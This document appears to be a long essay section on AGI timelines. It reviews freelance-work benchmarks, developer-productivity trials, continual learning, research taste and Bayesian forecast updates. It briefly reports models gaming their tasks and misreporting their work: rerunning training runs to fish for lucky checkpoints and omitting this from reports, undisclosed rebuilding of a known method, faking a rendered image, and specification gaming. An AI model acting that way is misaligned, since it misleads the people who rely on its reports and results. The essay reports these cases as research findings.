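Tests closer to paid work avoid some of these problems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animations, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set was worth $143,991.

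An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people independently compare it with the freelancer's, judging whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. If at least two of them think so, the project counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

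The judges agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round of tests, which is less reassuring than it sounds because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI produces more complex work, so the judges matter more now than they did in 2025.

The table shows the best score at four points. The last figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the two before it are from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

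| Reported | Best agent | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise came from better harnesses. By mid-2026 the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. An employer could use the same setup, so the higher scores still fairly measure what AI can do.

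In 2025 the judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. These early failures seldom looked like failed logic puzzles. Mazeika and colleagues thought that many arose because the agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building or playing a game. AI judges had similar trouble. The Decoder reports that they scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as people did, partly because they did not open the files in the right software. In one project GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed.

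Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are private, which reduces contamination, but AI companies now report the score when they launch a model and so have a reason to train for it. The index also excludes work that was hard to judge on the researchers' platform, work that took time to show results, and jobs that involve dealing with clients or colleagues, such as tutoring and project management. An agent that completed every project could therefore still be worse than people at much remote work.

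### Exam questions, guesses and long documents

Humanity's Last Exam is a more traditional test, with 2,500 difficult academic questions. The best score reported in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with the help of tools. The next table shows results on the exam and the freelance projects for the four models that Anthropic compares on both.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
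|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

The model with the best exam score also completed the most freelance projects, but among the other models, exam scores are a poor predictor of freelance work. GPT-6 Astra scored more than eight points lower than Fable 5.1 on the exam but did at least as well on the projects. No one could have predicted from the exam results alone that Fable 5.2 would complete about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5.

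Exams also tend to hide what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. AA-Omniscience measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly, or declined. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It also measured 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

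These hallucination rates are not shares of all answers, but they can be combined with the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net scores were 48 for Opus 5.5 and 54 for Carbon. Together, the figures imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and just 5% wrongly. A company that can't check every answer might sensibly prefer Carbon, even though it gets fewer questions right. Because leading models differ so much, frequent guessing doesn't look unavoidable with present methods.

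Strict scoring can also show how small errors spoil a whole piece of work. The GDP.pdf benchmark asks questions about long professional documents and gives credit only if the answer meets all of an expert's criteria, about 13 per document. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026, with a score of 33.2%. If errors were independent, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would get about that score. If the benchmark gave points for each criterion separately, the same answers might make it look nearly saturated.

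### Programmers with and without AI

None of these tests shows whether AI helps people in their own jobs. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the summary of a trial METR ran in early 2025 to study this directly. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

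The finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

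METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some of the developers who liked AI most refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time. If tasks like these were missing from the sample, the average would be too low. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI helped, and has been redesigning the study. The results also come from models now several generations old, so they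 are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

### How fast the gap is closing

On self-contained digital projects, the gap between AI performance on tests and on actual work is closing quickly. Odds, or successes divided by failures, are a simple way to measure the speed, because percentages must slow down as they approach 100. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's odds rose 27-fold, from 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026, doubling about every 2.6 months. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the odds of success on freelance projects more than tripled, while those on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 1.5-fold.

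If the odds kept doubling at that rate, the best agent would complete 90% of the projects around the end of August 2027. This extrapolation is fragile. Fable 5.1 barely improved on Fable 5, so much of the recent speed comes from a single model, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways the past rate does not capture.

Progress on real jobs seems slower. By OpenAI's figures, the agents' odds of success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled about every four and a half months between March and October 2026, if the mix of tasks stayed the same. FrontierCode 2.0 grades code changes by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on that test, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

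There are early signs of an effect on employment. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated companies' exposure to AI agents from how their share prices moved with the use of agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, mainly in less senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once he accounted for agents. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and the effect is small compared with the rise in test scores. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that demand on Upwork was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects there had larger budgets and involved more hours.

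These figures don't measure how fast AI is improving at work the Remote Labor Index leaves out, such as teaching a student for a year or managing a team. A critic can still reasonably expect slow progress there, but can no longer cite the low scores from 2025 as evidence that AI does well only on tests.

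## Whether human-level AI needs the missing abilities, and how soon they could come

Teaching a student for a year or managing a team requires things that current models do badly, such as learning from last month's mistakes. The critics' fourth premise is that human-level AI requires such abilities, and the fifth is that they will arrive too late for the forecasts to come true. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six of them: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It bases its AGI timeline on how long each one will take to solve. It also denies that language models have made progress on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in METR's time horizons.

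A missing ability delays human-level AI only if nothing can substitute for it. A person with a poor memory can hold down a demanding job with a good notebook. An AI might compensate with substitutes such as written notes, long context, tools or many copies of itself, but some abilities are much easier to replace than others.

### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. During a task, the model can use anything in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. It keeps nothing after the task unless the software running it has saved notes. A person in a new job, by contrast, keeps getting better at it for months. AI researchers call this ability continual learning.

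Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, built the best-known case for a later date on this difference. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make small language-model tools for producing the podcast. He thinks it is hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of the models because they can't absorb corrections as an employee can. He therefore disagrees with people who say that today's models would transform the economy even if progress stopped, and that big companies are slow to use them because their managers are stodgy. According to a summary of the video version, he forecast at the time that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do.

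Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that models stuck at the level of 2025 would still transform the economy, because people would gradually rearrange work around what the models could do. He may be right, but his reply is about economic impact, not human-level ability. If a company redesigns a job so that a model that can't learn continually can do half of it, the model still doesn't match a professional at the original job.

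By December 2025 Patel expected the ability to come in stages. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared it with learning from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 could do a little in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would be real progress, but he thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. That would be between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035, and the early end of this range is compatible with the Metaculus median. He also doubted that the first company to make progress would get far ahead of the others, since it would have only a partial solution. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Patel was among the people who revised their views, and thezvi describes these revisions as moves towards shorter timelines.

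### Notes and long context as substitutes

Epoch AI has tested whether written notes can replace continual learning. In the test, models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. They may keep notes between games, and only the last games count. An expert reached 20 of the game's 21 objectives.

The first results came in July 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same after up to 30 games as at the start. They kept choosing similar decks of cards, although the best deck might be worth twice as much as the worst. They also took on far too much fatigue, which uses up a player's cards and ends the day early. An expert player took about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1, and random play took 3.5. The models gained only 2 to 3.5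 objectives when the testers gave them an experienced player's advice, so the models' own bad notes were not the whole problem.

Epoch AI then measured learning more directly by comparing a model's best score after eight practice games with its score without practice. At the end of July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Average scores had also passed the median human player's. GPT-6 Astra, like the best human player before it, found a card that let it skip much of the game's strategy, and Epoch AI banned the card.

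These results came only three months after a report that found no evidence of learning at all. But the game is short compared with a job. A person needs two to four hours for one playthrough, so ten playthroughs are a week's work at most. Auditors whom Epoch AI hired in July found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and notes kept this way for a year would be very poor.

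Longer context could replace some of the notes. The largest windows in Epoch AI's tests hold about a million tokens. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for a working year of 2,000 hours would hear 18 million words, or roughly 24 million tokens. That would fill the window 24 times, not counting anything the person saw. But most of what people hear at work isn't worth keeping, and a model that could pick out the important twenty-fourth would not need the rest. 80,000 Hours thinks that more pretraining and longer context might together get AI far enough without a breakthrough in continual learning.

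A developer can also retrain the shared model on what its copies learned in many jobs, which is how Patel himself expects AI to improve. This would suit skills that many employers want, but it works less well for knowledge that only one office needs or that a client wouldn't let the developer collect.

### Learning from few examples

An AI could keep learning after training but learn too slowly to be useful. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental.

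For skills that many people use, copying can make up for slow learning. If an AI needed 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a job that takes the person two years, it would need 2,000 years of practice, but 10,000 copies working at once would complete that in about ten weeks. If the developer can combine what the copies learned, every later copy starts with the skill, whereas each new human worker has to be trained.

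The calculation assumes that all 10,000 copies have tasks to practise on. Programming exercises are easy to produce in the thousands, but nobody can create thousands of currency crises for an AI to manage. The same problem arises when a job changes faster than the copies can learn it. In both cases, an AI would have to learn from a few examples, as a person does.

However, a model that learns slowly in training can still learn quickly during a task. GPT-6 Astra took an enormous amount of data to train, but it then worked out most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person. Human-level AI has to learn quickly during tasks, but it may never need to learn efficiently in training, as long as developers can pay for the data.

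### Judgement on long and ill-defined work

Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train AI on work that nobody can quickly grade, and the training data contain little record of how people do it. Software engineers, for instance, spend much of their time on one such task, working out what to build. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours considers this difficulty the strongest argument against human-level AI by 2030.

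A system would probably need this ability to meet the LEAP or TED-AI definition, since both cover office work in general. Models don't yet have enough of it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

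Some employers are more impressed. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's reports started out insightful but then turned to "garbage". By May he was saying that AI agents did in hours or days work that usually took people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. His remarks are anecdotal, but he had no obvious reason to overpraise AI in May that he hadn't had in January.

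The most promising substitute is to break long work into short pieces that a program or another AI can check. This method let a small model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In an ill-defined project, though, much of the judgement lies in deciding what the pieces are and when each is finished. If a human manager makes those decisions, the company has a very productive tool but still needs the manager. So premise 4 looks sound for this ability, at least under definitions of human-level AI that cover whole occupations.

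### Research taste

Most jobs need little research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue, but forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depend on it. According to thezvi, AI research still needs people because they have better ideas and taste, and once that changes "the rest follows".

OpenAI's report of November 2026 contains some of the best evidence on which research abilities AI still lacks. OpenAI's researchers said they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. One of them had no confidence that the advantage in choosing ideas would last. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, researchers working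 on pretraining said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

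Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shows a similar weakness in biology. Anthropic's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data. But the report also says the model overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was, and was bad at telling which technical details mattered.

Many copies of an AI could make up for some of this by trying more ideas. If one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works and one in forty of an AI's does, the AI needs four times as many experiments for the same number of successes. That is practical when each experiment takes an hour on one chip, but not when each is a training run that occupies a large data centre for weeks. Small experiments can't always replace the large ones, because some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a big one.

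Trying more ideas also produces more false successes. If an AI tests 1,000 worthless ideas and chance makes one test in twenty look like an improvement, about 50 ideas will look like discoveries, and somebody will have to find out that they aren't. OpenAI's researchers already complain of "AI slop" that needs close review before they can try it at scale. So testing many ideas can partly replace taste in proposing them, but it increases the need for judgement about the results.

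### Automating one job or all of them

How much uneven ability matters depends on which job AI has to do first. A SAR only has to be good at AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much of AI research is speeding up software, running experiments and building interfaces, and that a great deal of this is software engineering, which models do well. In OpenAI's survey, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

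If that is right, a SAR might not need several of the missing abilities, and it could then help develop them. It wouldn't need to learn a new office's habits from a few examples, because its developer could retrain it on the company's research records. Its first project could be a better method of continual learning. Poor research taste is therefore a stronger objection to the forecasts than a poor bedside manner, because only poor research taste would prevent AI from working on its other weaknesses.

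AI research involves more than programming, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If people still have to do one of these four kinds of work, that can slow down the rest.

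The requirement is much harder to meet if AI must cover every occupation. Suppose there are 100 different kinds of office job, and by some date an AI has a 99% chance of being good enough at each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it is good enough at all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The true figure would be higher, because a model that is good at one job is usually good at similar ones. But if a definition of AGI includes every job, AI meets it only when it can do the most difficult one. For LEAP's definition, that might well be a job that depends on continual learning.

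### How often new methods arrive

Todd says that new drivers of progress, such as training models to reason, have appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances, such as deep learning or the transformer, roughly every ten years. He expects at least one new driver by 2030 and notes that researchers are already working on continual learning and on learning from little data.

If advances arrive at random but at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one within t years is:

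P = 1 − e^(−rt)

Here r is the average number of advances per year. For an advance that comes once in ten years, r is 0.1, and the chance of it coming within four years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If research goes twice as fast, r becomes 0.2 and the chance rises to 55%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. Four years from now is the end of 2030, and the LEAP experts' median is about 24 years away.

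| Average rate | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 18% | 39% | 70% |
| One in 10 years | 33% | 63% | 91% |
| One in 5 years | 55% | 86% | 99% |
| One in 2 years | 86% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The result depends most on which row of the table applies. If continual learning needs something as deep as the transformer, premise 5 is more likely true than false for 2030, unless research speeds up. If it needs only another driver like reasoning models, premise 5 is probably false. Patel's gradual version fits the second case better. Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 still expected AGI to take a decade, called the remaining problems "tractable, but they're still difficult", which suggests they need hard engineering more than one great idea.

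The 33% is too high for several reasons. The next deep advance may not supply the ability that AI lacks. If only half of such advances would, the relevant rate is one in 20 years and the chance by the end of 2030 is 18%. If human-level AI needs two separate advances, each with a 33% chance, the chance of getting both in time is only 11%. Turning an idea into a product also takes time. If that takes two years, two years remain for the discovery, and the chance is again 18%.

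Other considerations make the estimate too low. The necessary idea may already exist. Deep learning combined insights from the 1970s and 1980s with much more data and computing power, so progress after 2010 depended partly on faster chips. Companies also employ far more researchers than they did at the time of the earlier advances, although discoveries get harder to make. The rate itself is very uncertain because it comes from only two or three events, whose dates people could reasonably dispute.

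The doubled rate is also an assumption. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is about benchmark scores, which a company can raise quickly through many small improvements without having deep ideas more often. If deep ideas come only 17% faster, the increase OpenAI's figures suggest for its own models' progress, the chance within four years is 37%.

Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Even if he is right, premise 5 doesn't follow, because a weak feedback loop can speed up research for a few years before it fades, and the 55% requires only four years of faster research. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but doubts that it will run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual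 breakthrough.

### Whether AI can invent the methods

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether AI could make such a discovery. Its benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen SDPO, each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip and no internet access. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the new method achieved.

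On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, the share fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

The models' reports were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. This is an example of the problem of false successes, made worse because the models were deliberately exploiting luck.

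Two newer models probably had SDPO in their training data, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. If the answer was in their training data, their failure must have come from carrying out the idea, and better taste alone would not have been enough.

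Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a budget for chips and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the results as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

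In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents did all the engineering without help, and some of their first ideas impressed the reviewers. But they dropped those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never seriously changed course again. They had been told to get reviews from other AIs, which found many of the flaws that the experts later noticed. Those reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures.

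Both tests are small. Epoch AI's covered one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues' covered two papers. The graders in the second test had written those papers, knew that an AI had produced the work they were grading, and may have preferred their own approach. Epoch AI also set a high standard, because researchers publish the methods that worked. Most people who used 3,000 chip-hours to look for a new training method would probably fall short of SDPO too, and no human group attempted the task. Epoch AI's result shows that these models could not do on demand what a successful team had done, but not how they compare with an average researcher.

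### Research that a program can grade

AI does much better when a program can grade the result. Anthropic gave AI agents a problem in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score runs from 0, if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it does as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, so the comparison is not equal, but a company would gladly pay that much for such a result.

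Another contest is to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the record with a substantial idea of its own, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes. As the title suggests, Fable 5 was also good at exploiting the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague request. Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

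*An apple picking model for AI R&D* explains this pattern by comparing discoveries to apples. AI quickly picks the low ones, such as better settings for an existing method, while people have found the higher ones, such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's parameters during training. The post quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been very good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in a long list. That was a fair description of AI in mathematics at the time, but AI has since solved hundreds of the field's most important problems, so the difficulty of the discoveries it can make is not fixed. However, a proof can be checked as soon as it is finished, while a new training method may show its value only after an expensive run.

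Methods for continual learning fall somewhere in between. A researcher can write a program that measures whether a model improves at a board game with practice, and AI agents could then try thousands of ways to raise the score. It would take much longer to find out whether the best method also helps a model improve over a year of accounting work. So AI will probably speed up the search for partial solutions well before it can solve continual learning alone.

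OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds and deep advances then come five times as often as before, the chance of at least one by the end of 2030 is about 77%, compared with 33% if research never speeds up. The fivefold increase is invented, but the gap between the two figures shows how much premise 5 depends on whether AI acquires research taste in the next year or two. Lifland and colleagues think it will. In a typical run of their model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The people at OpenAI who work with these systems every day don't yet think AI has reached that level.

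## How far a reasoning failure should move a forecast

When researchers report that AI has poor research taste, or that it fails a puzzle a child could do, a forecaster has to decide how many years' delay that implies. The usual method is to ask how probable the evidence was if human-level AI is coming early, and how probable it was if human-level AI is coming late. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds she had before:

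odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if early) / P(evidence if late)

The odds are the probability of an early date divided by the probability of a late one. If the evidence is equally probable whether the date is early or late, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change, even if the evidence embarrasses AI companies.

### One new failure

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which makes her odds 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Researchers then publish a task that people pass and the best models fail. This failure is weaker evidence for a later date than it may seem, because AI will keep failing at some things people find easy until it reaches human level, and under some definitions even after that. Researchers in 2026 should still be finding such failures whether human-level AI arrives in 2029 or 2045.

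Suppose a new failure has a probability of 0.90 if the date is early and 0.97 if it is late. These numbers, like the others in the example, are invented. The likelihood ratio is then 0.93, which lowers the odds of an early date to 0.62 and her forecast from 40% to 38%.

The change is small because she expected the news. Before the study came out, she should have put the chance of someone finding a failure of this kind at 94% (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.97). If researchers had searched just as hard and found none, her forecast would have moved much more, rising to 69%, because that result has a probability of 0.10 if the date is early and 0.03 if it is late.

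Critics usually present a list of failures. Ten independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.93, would lower her forecast to 24%, and about 24 of them would lower it to 10%. But the failures on these lists are seldom independent. A model may fail an altered school problem and an altered river-crossing puzzle for the same reason, so someone who knows about one failure should not be very surprised by the other. Critics also search for failures and have endless tasks to try, so they could compile a long list whether human-level AI was four years away or twenty. It would be more useful to know whether the same search finds fewer failures in each new model.

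### A failure that lasts

Whether later models still have the failure is much better evidence. If human-level AI is coming by 2030, developers must be removing obstacles quickly, and an important failure should seldom persist through two more generations of models. Suppose the chance that it does is 15% if human-level AI arrives by 2030 and 45% if it arrives later. Each row of the table starts from a 40% chance of arrival by 2030.

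| Evidence | Probability if early | Probability if late | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a new failure | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 38% |
| The failure outlasts two generations of models | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 18% |
| Developers fix it within two generations | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 51% |

If she starts from 38% instead, having already counted the discovery, the last two forecasts are 17% and 49%.

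Either the failure lasts or developers fix it. Starting from 40%, she should give a 33% chance that it lasts (0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.45) and a 67% chance that it is fixed. Her forecast would fall to 18.2% if it lasts and rise to 50.7% if it is fixed. Weighted by their chances, these average 40% again (0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 50.7%). The average always matches her current forecast, because if she expected her forecast to be lower on average in a year, she would already have a reason to lower it today.

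So anyone who would move to a later date because a failure lasted must be willing to move to an earlier one when developers fix it. The two moves can differ in size. Here a fix is more likely than a lasting failure, so it raises the forecast by only 11 percentage points, while a lasting failure lowers it by 22. A critic who moved to a later date in March 2026 because of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 should have moved to an earlier one by September, when a model got a nearly perfect score with its developer's settings. Likewise, someone who counts each fix as evidence for 2030 must also count the failures that remain, such as models' trouble telling what a user wants.

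How far the median moves depends on the rest of the distribution. A forecaster might give human-level AI a 38% chance by the end of 2030, then 6%, 5% and 4% for the next three years and 2% a year until 2040, which puts her median in 2033. With the same likelihood ratios, a new failure leaves the median in 2033, a lasting failure moves it to 2038, and a fix moves it to 2031. The calculation is crude because it treats 2031 and 2060 as equally late.

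Two other judgements can shrink these effects. The first is whether human-level AI needs the ability at all, the critics' fourth premise. Suppose the forecaster who started at 40% thinks there is only a 50% chance that it does, and that if it doesn't, the failure would last with probability 0.45 whether human-level AI arrives early or late. If the date is early, the probability that the failure lasts is then 0.30, the average of 0.15 (if the ability is needed) and 0.45 (if it isn't). Her forecast falls to 31% instead of 18%.

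The second question is whether companies trained for the test. A famous failure attracts so much work that developers might well fix it even if human-level AI is far off. If the chance of a fix is 90% when human-level AI is coming early and 80% when it is coming late, a fix raises a 40% forecast of early arrival only to 43%.

She should also decide beforehand what counts as a new model generation and what counts as a fix. Companies now release new models every few months, and a different harness can turn a failing score into a passing one. If she chooses the rules after seeing the results, she can find support for whatever she already believed.

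### Why forecasts moved later in 2025

Forecasters have had several chances to make such changes, because dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that the Metaculus median for general AI went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question gives somewhat different dates but a similar delay.

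The next table shows some of the main changes. Dates are medians unless the row gives a percentage. The milestones differ between rows, so the old and new forecasts are comparable only within a row.

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 | 25% | About 15% |
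| April 2025 to January 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Eli Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 |

Greenblatt explained his change in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year he had thought that much more reinforcement learning might give models a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the long-run average of 210, but without the large jumps he had considered plausible. He expected it to double about every 170 days after that. At that rate,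 models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in four years, and he thought full automation would take substantially longer.

His odds for the start of 2029 fell from 0.33 to 0.18, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53. Eight months of steady progress changed his forecast far more than one new failure would change that of the forecaster in the example. *The Illusion of Thinking*, the year's most famous study of reasoning failures, had come out two months earlier but was not among his reasons. He turned out to be somewhat too pessimistic about the trend, since the horizon has doubled about every four months.

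Andrej Karpathy's reasons in October 2025 were closer to the critics' argument. He told Dwarkesh Patel that people should speak of a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports his complaint that agents were cognitively inadequate, had no working memory and could not reliably handle complex tasks on a computer. "They just don't work", he said. These complaints concern missing abilities, but they were a general judgment of the agents of the time and were not based on a particular reasoning study. His standard was also high. Willison (2025) points out that Karpathy meant an agent one could hire like an employee or intern, which is more than most people mean by the word.

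The AI Futures Project's new model, released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group says improvements to the model caused more of this change than new evidence did. The main difference was that the forecasters now expected less help from AI research assistants in the years before coding is fully automated. Wiblin describes one correction, which allowed for discoveries becoming harder to find as a field advances. Lifland then put his own median for automated coding a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might have unknown flaws and developers might run short of training data.

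Kokotajlo wrote that he had been "very unimpressed by the discourse around limitations of the current paradigm", because developers had overcome one supposed limitation after another. He made exceptions for continual learning and data efficiency, which he thought were especially plausible obstacles.

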